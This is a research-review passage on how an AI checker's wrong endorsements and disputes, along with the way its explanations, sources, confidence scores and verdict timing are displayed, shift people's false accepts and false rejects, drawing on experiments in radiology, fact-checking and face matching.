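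People are probably also less likely to reject a correct output when they can easily check the fault the AI alleges. In the breast-screening study, second readers corrected 63 per cent of the AI's false marks on large calcium deposits, 46 per cent of those on tiny deposits and 21 per cent of those on benign masses. Large deposits often look harmless, while a benign mass can look like cancer until someone does an ultrasound or a biopsy. But the study did not vary how much readers could check, and the marks may have differed in other ways.

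When people can't check a dispute at all, they may rely on what they would have assumed without the AI. Unaided judges believed 81 per cent of the statements about weekend plans, so an accusation had to overcome a strong inclination to believe them. He and colleagues cite evidence that people tend to be sceptical of online news. If so, wrongly disputing a true headline would reinforce doubts they already had. To test this, researchers could attach the same false objections to programs that participants expect to work and to programs they expect to fail, and let only half of the participants run the code.

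## Which error wrong advice produces more often

Wrong advice does not consistently produce one error more than the other. Five experiments report separate results for wrong endorsements and wrong disputes, and these results conflict. Four of them, on chest X-rays, prescribing, mammograms and teaching videos, appear earlier in this report. In the fifth, reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked laypeople to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of cells.

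In the table, the candidate is always a claim that nothing is wrong: the patient needs no follow-up scan, the prescription is safe, the mammogram is normal, the patient is healthy, or the teaching is good.

| Experiment | False accepts without AI | False accepts after a wrong endorsement | False rejects without AI | False rejects after a wrong dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein and colleagues, chest X-rays | 2.7% | 33.0% | 51.4% | 86.0% |
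| Lyell and colleagues, prescribing | 49.1% | 77.8% | 7.4% | 64.3% |
| Taib and colleagues, mammograms | 29% | 61% | 79% | 61% |
| Vicente and Matute, cell samples | Not measured | 24% | Not measured | 35% |
| *EduPanel*, teaching videos | Not measured | 49% | Not measured | 60% |

In the prescribing experiment, wrong disputes raised false rejects about twice as much as wrong endorsements raised false accepts. In the mammogram experiment, false accepts rose but false rejects fell, probably in part because the readers had become more willing to clear patients by the second session.

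### Chest X-rays

When the sham AI called four cancers normal, the radiologists' false-accept rate on them rose by 30.3 points. When it called eight healthy chests abnormal, their false-reject rate on those rose by 34.6 points. These increases are similar, but other ways of comparing them give opposite answers. False accepts rose more relative to their starting rate, becoming about 12 times as common, while false rejects became 1.7 times as common. But wrong advice removed a larger share of the right decisions the radiologists had made without the AI on the healthy chests (about 71 per cent) than on the cancers (about 31 per cent).

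Percentage points are the most useful of these measures for predicting harm, because multiplying them by the number of wrong verdicts gives the number of extra errors. The analysis included five radiologists' readings, so the AI caused about six extra false accepts and 14 extra false rejects. That gap is mostly because the researchers planted twice as many wrong disputes as wrong endorsements.

The unaided false-reject rate may have been as high as 51.4 per cent because the eight images the researchers chose for the AI to misjudge looked suspicious. They also told the radiologists that all the patients were smokers aged 55 to 75, which may have made an unnecessary scan seem much less serious than a missed cancer. With clearer images, wrong disputes would have had more room to raise the rate, but they might also have been less convincing.

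Bernstein and colleagues varied whether they told the radiologists that the AI's result would stay in the patient's file or be deleted. In one session, they also drew a box around the suspicious area whenever the AI classified an image as abnormal.

| AI result | False accepts after a wrong endorsement | False rejects after a wrong dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
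| Kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Deleting the result and adding the box were each followed by a 5.5-point fall in false rejects, or about two readings out of 40. That fall was statistically significant for deletion (p = 0.03) but could be chance for the box (p = 0.19). False accepts also fell with both changes, significantly for the box (p = 0.04), though the fall with deletion could be chance (p = 0.13). These results don't show that deletion affects only false rejects and boxes only false accepts.

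The researchers suggest that radiologists are less willing to contradict an AI when there is a record of the disagreement. This agrees with the mock-jury experiments. The effect could be stronger in a hospital, where patients can sue over a decision, which nobody could do in this study.

The box result is harder to explain, because the AI drew no box on the four cancers it missed. The researchers think the boxes saved the radiologists effort on the marked images, which left them more attention for the rest. But the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists were reading the same X-rays for the fourth time, so practice could also explain the improvement.

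### The same picture with the opposite error

Vicente and Matute compared the two kinds of AI error using the same images of dark and light cells. Half of the participants learned that mostly dark cells meant disease, and the other half learned that mostly light cells did. In the second and third experiments, the AI misclassified every sample with 60 per cent dark cells. Its error on a given image was therefore a missed disease for one half of the participants and a false alarm for the other, so differences between images could not bias the comparison.

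In the second experiment, 198 people classified 60 samples with the AI, which was wrong on ten of them. People who had not been warned about AI errors followed the AI's false alarms 35 per cent of the time and its missed diseases 24 per cent of the time. Those who had been warned followed false alarms less often than missed diseases, at 15 and 19 per cent. Overall, whether the AI raised a false alarm or missed a disease made no reliable difference to how often people followed it (p = 0.27). The reported spread of scores implies a margin of error of about 15 points on the 11-point gap in the unwarned group, so the experiment could have missed a substantial difference.

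The third experiment added a group that worked without AI. This group misclassified only 4 per cent of the samples that the AI got wrong, compared with 35 per cent for people who had the AI and no warning, so the AI caused most of these errors. Errors were again somewhat more common when the correct answer was "healthy" (p = 0.06), but that comparison included the unaided group, who saw no AI errors. If wrong disputes were more persuasive than wrong endorsements, the gap should have been larger among people who used the AI, but it was not detectably larger (p = 0.62). People may instead have leaned towards "diseased" when unsure.

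The researchers had expected people to follow false alarms more readily, since missing a disease is usually the worse error. They found no clear difference, but the participants were laypeople judging an invented disease, and the study stated no consequences for either error. The result is therefore weak evidence about doctors, who have reasons to treat the two errors differently.

### Praise and criticism of teaching videos

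The experts in the *EduPanel* study caught 51 per cent of the planted scores that were too generous and 40 per cent of those that were too harsh. They also objected to 10 per cent of the correct scores. If the claim under review is that the teaching is good, the experts caught wrong endorsements somewhat more often than wrong disputes.

The comparison rests on only nine generous errors and 17 harsh ones. Experts caught 29 per cent of scores that were off by two points and 55 per cent of those off by four, so the result could change if one kind had larger errors on average. The researchers also pooled false alarms about correct praise with those about correct criticism. Experts who were more suspicious of all praise would catch more false praise without being better at telling it from deserved praise.

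An error also counted as "caught" only if the expert rated their agreement 1 or 2 out of 5. The 49 and 60 per cent in the table therefore include experts who gave a neutral 3, some of whom may have kept a correct score of their own.

In normal use, most of EduPanel's errors would probably be wrong endorsements, because its own scores were too high by an average of 0.67 points on visual aspects of the videos and 0.24 points on aspects it could judge from the transcript. By contrast, nearly two-thirds of the planted errors were wrong disputes. Experts could therefore accept more wrong endorsements than wrong disputes in normal use, even if they catch a larger share of the wrong endorsements.

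### Two splits that do not separate the errors

A study can report results separately by whether the AI was right and by whether disease was present, and still not show which error wrong advice causes. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025), 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers looked for abnormalities in X-rays of arms and hands. The AI was right on 12 of the 21 examinations, and nine of the 21 showed disease.

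| Examinations | Accuracy before AI feedback | Accuracy after the AI's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| AI wrong | 62.3% | 57.5% |
| Disease present | 62.7% | 70.3% |
| Disease absent | 47.8% | 53.4% |

If the candidate is "this X-ray is normal", errors on examinations with disease are false accepts. The students' false-accept rate rose from 36.7 to 40.1 per cent, while the qualified radiographers' rate fell from 31.6 to 15.2 per cent. These figures combine examinations that the AI judged correctly with those it misjudged, so wrong endorsements might have misled the students, or the students might have ignored correct disputes. To tell which happened, Rainey and colleagues would have needed to divide the "AI wrong" results by whether disease was present.

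When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 4.8 points to 57.5 per cent. The unaided average for all 21 examinations was 52.2 per cent, so comparing those two percentages would make the fall look like an improvement.

### Compliance and reliance

People can respond differently to a machine's alarms than to its silence. *Compliance* is the tendency to act when an alarm sounds, and *reliance* is the tendency to assume that all is well when no alarm sounds. "Reliance" is narrower here than in "over-reliance", which covers following wrong advice of either kind. Too much compliance when an AI checker disputes an output leads to false rejects, and too much reliance when it endorses one leads to false accepts.

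Douer and Meyer describe compliance and reliance as somewhat independent. In theory, compliance should depend on how often alarms are right, and reliance on how often silence is right. False alarms should therefore reduce compliance, and misses should reduce reliance. The next table shows how often alarms and silence are right in the worked example of 1,000 candidates when the AI makes 60 more false alarms or 60 more misses.

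| AI | Endorsements that are right | Disputes that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.3% | 63.6% |
| 60 more wrong disputes | 91.7% | 50.0% |
| 60 more wrong endorsements | 85.7% | 50.0% |

Extra wrong disputes make disputes less reliable but leave endorsements almost as reliable as before. Extra wrong endorsements make endorsements less reliable, and they also make disputes less reliable because the AI disputes fewer wrong candidates while still disputing 80 correct ones. A person who tracked these rates perfectly would therefore lose confidence in disputes after either change, but lose much confidence in endorsements only after extra wrong endorsements.

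Some experiments support the theory of two separate responses. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues gave pilots of simulated drones no monitor, a monitor that was always right, or one of two monitors that were 60 per cent reliable, one prone to false alerts and the other to misses. Their results were consistent with the theory. In related drone experiments with unreliable aids, pilots handled system failures worse when the aid gave false alarms, and did worse on their other tasks when it was prone to misses. The theory predicts this, since a pilot who no longer trusts the aid's silence has to keep checking the instruments.

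Other results count against full independence between compliance and reliance. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, found that false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, while misses reduced only reliance. In an experiment with aids that were between 55 and 100 per cent reliable, false alarms mainly affected compliance and misses mainly affected reliance, but each also had some effect on the other response. However, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the relation between reliance and compliance in an aided visual scanning*, found that compliance was relatively stable and unaffected by how often the aid was right when it stayed silent, which is irrelevant to compliance.

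The evidence therefore favours two overlapping responses, with false alarms probably damaging trust more widely than misses. False alarms barely change how often the system is right when it raises no alarm, so its reliability does not justify this wider loss of trust. People may lose confidence in the whole system because a false alarm interrupts them and is easy to notice, whereas they may never discover a miss. Bartlett and McCarley (2018), in *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation whose response bias*, tested whether people instead prefer an aid whose response bias matches their own. They used points to encourage different biases in a simulated baggage-screening task and found no such preference.

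False alarms that reduce compliance can change which error people make. Suppose users in the worked example grow tired of the AI's disputes and, after a dispute, accept 25 per cent of wrong candidates instead of 15, and 65 per cent of correct ones instead of 50. Their false rejects fall from 76 to 64, but their false accepts rise from 63 to 77. All the extra false accepts occur where the AI correctly disputed a wrong candidate, so a study of only the cases where the AI was wrong would miss them and record an improvement.

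This fatigue does not always develop. In the third experiment by Vicente and Matute, people followed the AI's wrong verdicts more often in the second half of the AI-assisted phase than in the first. More than 80 per cent of them later said they had noticed errors, and their average estimate of the error rate was close to the true 17 per cent. For fatigue to develop, people may need to learn which alarms were false, as a nurse does when she finds the patient well, or to see far more false alarms than these participants did.

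People can also give a good AI's verdicts too little weight. Douer and Meyer had 60 students accept or reject factory items using a red or green light, and gave them feedback after each decision. With an accurate system, students who were poor at the task should have moved their cut-off by 3.9 standard deviations between red and green, but they moved it by only 2.0. This measure combines compliance and reliance, so it does not show whether they distrusted the red light, the green light or both.

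### When the AI's leaning meets neglected base rates

*Base-rate neglect*, giving too little weight to how common something is, makes false rejects more likely when wrong outputs are rare. Suppose 5 per cent of outputs are wrong, and an AI disputes 70 per cent of the wrong ones and 10 per cent of the correct ones. Someone who assumes that half of all outputs are wrong will think a dispute is 87.5 per cent likely to be right, when the true figure is 27 per cent. If the AI instead disputes 90 per cent of wrong outputs and 30 per cent of correct ones, the same person will put the figure at 75 per cent, when it is 14 per cent.

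A model can acquire such a leaning from *class imbalance*, when its training data contain far more examples of one category than of others. In the experiment by von Felten and colleagues, the instructions described dengue as very rare and colds as extremely common, but most of one AI's training cases were dengue. Before seeing any advice, participants chose dengue less often than a cold, as the instructions implied they should. They chose influenza about as often as a cold, so they seemed to neglect the difference in how common those two illnesses were.

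The balanced AI's advice reduced participants' odds of choosing dengue over a cold by about 21 per cent. The regression results imply that the dengue-heavy AI's advice raised those odds by about 58 per cent. Participants' first answers, given before they saw the advice on each case, also shifted towards dengue as they worked with that AI, even though they often overruled its wrong advice on individual cases.

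Vicente and Matute found a similar carry-over after they switched the AI off. In their third experiment, people who had used it without a warning misclassified 24 per cent of the samples with 60 per cent dark cells, compared with 6 per cent for people who had never used it. An AI that tends to dispute outputs could therefore cause false rejects even on outputs it has not checked, and one that tends to endorse them could cause false accepts.

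The dengue experiment is weaker evidence about people's errors than about which diagnosis they favoured. The researchers drew the cases from a pool with equal numbers of each disease, so dengue was much more common in the task than the instructions suggested. Choosing dengue more often went against the stated base rates but was not necessarily a mistake. The researchers decided to analyse the drift over time only after registering their plan, so that result needs to be replicated.

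### Are false disputes easier to correct?

People can plausibly correct false disputes more easily than false endorsements. They can dismiss a false dispute by checking the specific fault it names, but they may have to search the whole output to discover that an endorsement is wrong.

Wrong disputes did at least as much harm as wrong endorsements in the prescribing and chest X-ray experiments. A box around the alleged abnormality showed radiologists exactly where to look, but they still made false rejects on 80.5 per cent of the healthy chests that the AI disputed. The false aneurysm marks studied by Kim and colleagues were just as specific, and they misled inexperienced readers but did not mislead very experienced ones.

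The teaching-video result is more direct evidence against the rule. The researchers kept only planted errors that experts could check against the video without outside knowledge, and the experts still caught false criticism less often than false praise. But some ratings concerned the whole video, such as whether the pacing suited the student, and experts cannot check criticism of the pacing against a single moment.

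It is still plausible that people correct a false dispute more easily when they can settle it with a test, such as running a program. A box on an X-ray shows where to look, but looking may not settle whether a shadow is a tumour.

An experiment could refute this claim by showing programmers correct programs with false objections. Half of the objections would name a fault that one quick test could rule out, and half would say only that the program may fail on some inputs. The claim would be wrong if the specific objections caused as many extra false rejects as the vague ones, even among people who ran the test.

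The experiment should also include faulty programs with specific and vague endorsements. A specific endorsement might be the claim that a program handles empty lists when it crashes on them, which one test would also reveal. If specific endorsements proved as easy to correct as specific objections, the advantage of disputes would come only from giving people something to test.

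## How the assistant's display shifts the errors

An AI checker can show people a bare verdict, its reasons, quotations from sources, a confidence score or arguments for both answers. Some displays help people tell correct outputs from wrong ones (a higher d′), while others only make them more inclined to accept or reject whatever they see (a change in c).

### Explanations that mostly raise acceptance

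*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared three displays. People were about equally good at telling correct answers from wrong ones with each display, but how often they accepted answers varied greatly. The study asked 162 people to check details that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place. About 30 per cent of the details were planted errors. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that a search program ranked as most relevant, and a third saw a language model's explanation of the answer. The paper gives each group's overall accuracy and acceptance rate, from which the rates of false accepts and false rejects can be calculated.

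| Display | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 91% | 26% | 2.0 | −0.35 | 45.8 |
| Three paragraphs | 84% | 19% | 1.9 | −0.07 | 33.0 |
| Explanation | 98% | 60% | 1.8 | −1.15 | 25.4 |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, so a study that reported nothing else would have made the explanations look like a harmless way to save time. In fact, people who read them accepted more than twice as many wrong answers as people with the article. (The d′ of 1.8 is imprecise, because the acceptance rate of 98 per cent is so close to 100.)

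The researchers told this group that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. But they had prompted that AI to justify every answer, and it only sometimes objected to a wrong one. Its explanations were therefore close to a blanket endorsement, which can't help people much in telling right answers from wrong ones.

In the worked example, with 800 correct and 200 wrong candidates, these rates would give 119 false accepts and 15 false rejects with explanations, and 39 false accepts and 127 false rejects with the three paragraphs. The explanations lead to fewer errors in total, but the paragraphs do less harm overall if a false accept is more than about 1.4 times as harmful as a false reject. Irons and colleagues suggest that people rejected some correct answers because the paragraphs didn't contain enough to confirm them, though they did not test this.

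A chatbot can also raise acceptance by asking questions before it answers. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), clarifying questions raised participants' agreement with correct responses from 61 to 76 per cent and with faulty ones from 39 to 52 per cent. The questions seem to have made people trust the responses more without making them much better at judging them, since d′ rose only from 0.56 to 0.66 while c moved from zero to −0.38.

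### Evidence without a verdict

The fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether people check facts better when they see what the AI found but not what it concluded. The study used 1,918 sentences from real Gemini answers, and three trained raters decided by majority vote whether each was accurate. The AI fact-checker correctly judged 87.7 per cent of the sentences, compared with 80.6 per cent for a majority vote of unaided crowd raters.

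On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62 per cent or less, it was right 60.5 per cent of the time, compared with 71.3 per cent for the majority vote of unaided raters. The researchers used these sentences to compare ten conditions, with an average of 72 people in each. One group had no AI help, eight saw different parts of the AI's output, and one saw two outputs that argued for opposite verdicts.

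Unaided individuals were right 67.3 per cent of the time. Search results and quoted evidence, without the AI's reasoning or judgments, raised this to 73.3 per cent. No other display produced a significant overall improvement.

| Display | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong | d′ for the AI's verdicts | c for the AI's verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 0.85 | −0.13 |
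| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 1.18 | −0.23 |
| Evidence, reasoning and judgments | 86% | About 45% | 0.95 | −0.60 |

The 45 per cent figure is estimated from this group's overall accuracy of 69.8 per cent. The last two columns apply d′ and c to the AI's verdicts rather than to the sentences. Their values are approximate, partly because the study counted abstentions as errors.

Showing raters the AI's reasoning and judgments raised their accuracy by about 15 points where the AI was right and lowered it by about 16 where it was wrong. Most of the change came from raters leaning more towards the AI. Showing only the evidence helped less where the AI was right, but it improved discrimination more and did not significantly reduce accuracy where the AI was wrong. An AI can find the right web page and still draw the wrong conclusion from it, and raters who see only the quotation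 can draw their own conclusions.

The study pools wrong endorsements with wrong disputes, so the errors behind the 45 per cent could be mostly false accepts, mostly false rejects or an even mix.

At the rates in the table, showing reasoning and judgments would produce more correct decisions than showing evidence alone if the AI were right more than about 74 per cent of the time. This threshold is only a rough guide, because raters might follow the AI more or less often on easier sentences.

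Raters were slower with every display than without help, so any benefit was in accuracy. Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they reached 80 per cent accuracy, but this did not stop them following wrong verdicts. On sentences that the AI misjudged, raters who saw its reasoning and judgments still did significantly worse than unaided raters offered the same bonus.

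### Showing the AI's confidence

Where the AI was wrong, people who saw its overall judgment and confidence did significantly worse than unaided raters (p = 0.042), even though its confidence never exceeded 62 per cent on the 280 sentences. The researchers told raters that they could read the confidence score as the likelihood that the AI was right, so a rater who took this literally would have given its verdict little weight.

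The evidence that the score itself caused harm is weak. People who saw the judgment without the score did not do significantly worse, but effects of almost the same size can fall on either side of the significance threshold. In the full display of evidence, reasoning and judgments, the estimated harm was slightly smaller with the score than without it.

These sentences also can't show what happens when an AI is wrong and highly confident, because all the scores were low. An experiment could test this by showing different people the same wrong verdict with a score of 55, 75 or 95 per cent. It would need to test endorsements and disputes separately, because a high score could increase false accepts and false rejects by different amounts.

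### Routing by confidence

Jain and colleagues also used confidence to decide which sentences people should judge. They kept the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62 per cent and used a majority vote of human raters for the other 280 sentences. About 92 per cent of the AI verdicts they kept were correct. When unaided raters judged the other sentences, overall accuracy was 89.3 per cent, compared with 87.7 per cent for the AI alone.

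When the raters could see the AI's search results and evidence, overall accuracy reached 91.3 per cent. The improvement over the AI alone is convincing, but it is less clear how much of it came from the evidence. The researchers usually compared assisted and unaided raters from the same round, but here the assisted raters came from a later round and the unaided raters from the first. The later round was open to people who had taken part before, so many of its raters may have had more practice.

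A third wave of experiments suggests that practice mattered a good deal. Unaided individuals were now right on 74.1 per cent of the 280 sentences, almost matching the 75.1 per cent for individuals who had evidence in the 91.3 per cent result. These practised raters no longer did significantly better with evidence than without it.

| Method | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% |
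| Routing, practised raters without help | 90.3% |
| Routing, practised raters with evidence | 90.5% |
| Routing, practised raters with the full display and confidence | 88.9% |

On the 280 sentences, practised raters who saw the full display with confidence were right 70.0 per cent of the time, significantly less often than those without help. People who have become good at a task have less to gain from an AI that is weak on the cases they are checking, and more to lose by following it.

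The researchers chose the 62 per cent threshold using the same sentences they tested it on, so routing may do somewhat worse on new ones. They also counted a tied human vote as "Inaccurate", which produces more false rejects and fewer false accepts. An organisation could reverse that rule if false rejects did more harm.

### Do only two-sided explanations improve discrimination?

Palod and colleagues randomly assigned their high-school graduates, who mostly could not verify the answers themselves, to five groups of 25. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out a long *reasoning trace* before it answers.

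One group saw only the answer. The others also saw the trace, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was correct, or arguments for and against it. The acceptance rates give these values:

| Display | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.19 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
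| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

People told correct answers from wrong ones about as well with traces as with two-sided explanations, and both groups were right 60.4 per cent of the time. Compared with people who saw the answer alone, those with traces accepted far more correct answers and almost exactly the same share of wrong ones. These figures do not support the paper's conclusion that only the two-sided explanation helped people tell correct answers from wrong ones and that traces were persuasive but not informative.

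Traces made people more inclined to accept outputs, while arguments for and against had no effect on this. If this difference is real, arguments for and against would be the better choice where false accepts do more harm, and traces would be better where false rejects do.

The sample is too small to establish that these differences are real. Each group made only about 100 judgments of correct answers and 100 of wrong ones. Even if all the judgments were independent, the difference between two values of d′ would have a margin of error of about 0.5. The gap between traces and the answer alone is 0.42, so even the largest improvement in the table could be due to chance. The shift towards accepting with traces is also within the margin of error. Four of the eight problems were the same for everyone, which makes comparisons between groups fairer but also makes the results depend heavily on a few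 problems.

Participants also reported whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. The paper's figures imply the following acceptance rates:

| Explanation and rating | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Trace, rated helpful | 89% | 84% |
| Trace, rated unhelpful | 53% | 22% |
| For and against, rated helpful | 73% | 45% |
| For and against, rated unhelpful | 52% | 50% |

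People who found a trace helpful accepted nearly every answer. They may have accepted the answer because the trace seemed clear, or called the trace helpful because they had already decided the answer was right. Either way, a developer who chose a display by asking users what helped could end up with more false accepts. The argument for the answer received the most "helpful" ratings, 83 per cent, and people who saw it accepted the most wrong answers.

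### Convincing explanations and arguments for both sides

An earlier experiment found a similar problem with explanations that argue for a wrong verdict. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowd workers, in five groups of 16, to judge claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. Some saw Wikipedia passages, some saw an explanation from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), and others saw both or a pair of opposing explanations. ChatGPT's verdicts were right for 78 per cent of the claims.

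| Display | Right when ChatGPT was right | Right when ChatGPT was wrong | d′ for ChatGPT's verdicts | c for ChatGPT's verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 61% | 49% | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| Passages | 79% | 54% | 0.91 | −0.35 |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% | 0.74 | −0.76 |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% | 0.76 | −0.23 |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | 0.95 | −0.65 |

As in the DeepMind study, the AI counts as "wrong" both when it endorses a false claim and when it disputes a true one. The fall from 49 to 35 per cent with wrong explanations has a margin of error of about 16 points, so it is only suggestive on its own. It is consistent with the larger DeepMind study, in which showing the AI's reasoning and judgments also reduced accuracy when the AI was wrong.

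Showing people the passages next to ChatGPT's explanation did little to protect them from its errors. When ChatGPT was wrong, they were right 43 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for people who saw only the passages. They do not seem to have ignored the passages, since they spent about as long on each claim as the passages-only group (2.7 minutes compared with 2.5). A developer who wants people to judge the evidence for themselves may have to hide the verdict at least until they have done so.

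Explanations for both sides removed most of people's bias towards ChatGPT's verdict, but people were about as good at telling right verdicts from wrong ones as they were with a single explanation. They did better when ChatGPT was wrong and worse when it was right. At these rates, the single explanation leads to more correct decisions whenever the AI is right more than about 60 per cent of the time. Palod and colleagues made their AI right only half the time, which favours a display that doesn't push people towards accepting.

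Experiments with more accurate models found no overall benefit from two-sided arguments. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 people questioned GPT-4 about problems that it got right 75 per cent of the time. Half of them first read its arguments for both possible answers, which improved their accuracy where the model was wrong but not overall. In the DeepMind study, raters who saw two opposing outputs were right 64.9 per cent of the time, not significantly different from the accuracy of unaided raters. That display had twice as much text as any other, so some raters may have skipped it.

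Two-sided arguments help people only if the case for the right answer is visibly better. Si and colleagues give the example of a false claim that Joe Torre ranked third in baseball history for wins as a manager. ChatGPT correctly ranked him fifth when arguing against the claim, but made up the third-place ranking when arguing for it. For other claims, it failed to produce an argument for the wrong side, so both explanations supported the same answer. That agreement gave people a useful clue, which would probably be rarer with a model that is better at arguing for falsehoods.

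### Sources and contradictions

Links to sources let people check an answer, but they can also make it look more credible to someone who never opens them. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested sources and explanations together in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Each of 308 people answered eight factual questions after seeing answers from a fictitious AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and some came with an explanation, clickable sources or both.

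| Display | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

The negative values of d′ mean that people accepted wrong answers more often than correct ones. The researchers chose questions that most people had got wrong in a pilot study, so the wrong answers often seemed more plausible. The levels in the table are therefore a poor guide to everyday questions, but the differences between displays are still informative.

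Showing sources raised d′ by almost 0.5 and barely changed people's leaning towards accepting or rejecting. Explanations mainly moved people towards accepting. Adding an explanation to the sources raised acceptance of wrong answers from 68.2 to 76.9 per cent and did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The AI had proposed every wrong answer that people accepted, so this is the clearest evidence in these experiments that sources and explanations can affect false accepts differently.

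Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. When Theta was wrong and sources were available, people who opened at least one were right 37.0 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent for those who opened none. People chose whether to click, so the gap may partly reflect differences in how careful or doubtful they were. Those who clicked still accepted nearly two-thirds of the wrong answers.

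The sources in this experiment were mostly accurate and relevant. Several participants said links made Theta's answers more credible, and some treated missing links as a warning. Invented or irrelevant links could therefore increase false accepts among people who don't open them, and missing links could increase false rejects.

Contradictions within an explanation can also reveal an error. One of Theta's explanations included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is only about half. People accepted 69.7 per cent of wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3 per cent of those with consistent ones. But only three explanations contained contradictions, and the researchers had not added them on purpose, so the difference could come from the questions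 themselves.

When people in the experiment by Si and colleagues had no passages to consult, contradictions were also the most common reason they gave for rightly rejecting a wrong explanation. This clue may become less common, since the models Wen and colleagues trained to win approval contradicted themselves less often.

Kim and colleagues suggest highlighting contradictions for users. In their materials, none of the 12 explanations for correct answers contained any, so highlighting would have exposed some wrong answers without casting doubt on any correct ones. But a program that searched for contradictions would sometimes flag consistent statements as contradictions. A test of such a program would therefore need to include correct answers with false flags, to measure how many false rejects those flags cause.

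## Who judges first, and how the judgments are combined

An organisation can show an AI's verdict alongside the output, after the person has made a first judgment, or only on request. It can also keep the AI's and the person's judgments separate and combine them by a rule. Most of the experiments so far showed the verdict alongside the output. In the chest X-ray experiment, wrong results shown this way raised false accepts and false rejects by similar amounts.

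People who see a verdict first may start from it and adjust too little, a bias called *anchoring*. One remedy, *cognitive forcing*, makes people think before they see the advice, for example by making them ask for it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this on choices about nutrition in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) and found less over-reliance than when explanations were shown immediately. But Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, point out that these results combine on-request explanations with other methods, so they don't show how well any single method worked.

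### Verdicts before, after and on request

Kokje and colleagues ran three experiments in which people in Germany judged whether two photographs showed the same man. A real face-recognition model supplied a verdict of "match" or "mismatch", which was right for 92.5 per cent of the pairs. A wrong "match" can lead people to accept that two different men are the same (a false accept), and a wrong "mismatch" can lead them to reject a true match (a false reject). The paper pools these two errors, so the effect of timing on each is unknown.

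In one experiment, 86 people judged 40 pairs without AI, 40 with the AI's verdict in view and 40 in two steps. In the two-step version, they answered first and saw the verdict only if it contradicted their answer, which they could then change. The table shows error rates calculated from the paper's breakdown of decisions.

| Pairs | Errors in first answers, before any verdict | Final errors, verdict shown at once | Final errors, verdict shown after a conflict |
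|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 10.6% | 6.0% | 4.3% |
| AI wrong | 25.6% | 28.3% | 37.6% |
| All | 11.7% | 7.7% | 6.8% |

Kokje and colleagues conclude that later advice can reduce over-reliance, but that people then reject more correct advice. The final answers in this experiment show the opposite. When the verdict came later, people did better where the AI was right and worse where it was wrong than when the verdict was in view. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

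The paper's conclusion rests partly on how often people agreed with the verdicts they saw. When a verdict appears only after a conflict, everyone who sees it has already disagreed with it, so agreement is bound to be lower. People handled these conflicts fairly well, switching to the AI's answer in 59 per cent of cases where it was right and 16 per cent where it was wrong. But for a quarter of the pairs that the AI misjudged, people's first answer matched the AI's wrong verdict, so no conflict appeared and the error went uncorrected.

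A wrong verdict added 12.0 points of error relative to people's first answers when it came after those answers, but only 2.7 when people saw it at once. This comparison is rough, because people who expect a second chance may take less care the first time. The result could also change with a different set of faces, because the AI misjudged only nine of the 120 pairs.

The experiment with verdicts on request fits the paper's conclusion better. Its 80 participants asked for the verdict on 26.5 per cent of pairs. They made more errors where the AI was right than people did when shown every verdict at once (p = 0.049), and somewhat fewer where it was wrong, though the second difference could be due to chance. Participants tended to follow the verdicts they asked for, probably because they asked when they were unsure. Letting people choose therefore protected them from wrong verdicts mainly on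 the pairs where they did not ask for one.

In the remaining experiment, everyone saw the verdict and could ask for a score showing how similar the faces were. They asked for it on 12.6 per cent of pairs, and followed the verdict less often when they did. They may have asked because they already doubted the verdict, so this doesn't show that the score made them more sceptical.

The lie-detection experiment with paid verdicts does give both error rates. Both were somewhat higher when people had to buy the verdict than when it appeared automatically. The differences could be due to chance, and the small charge may have discouraged people from looking at the verdict.

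### Separate judgments combined by a rule

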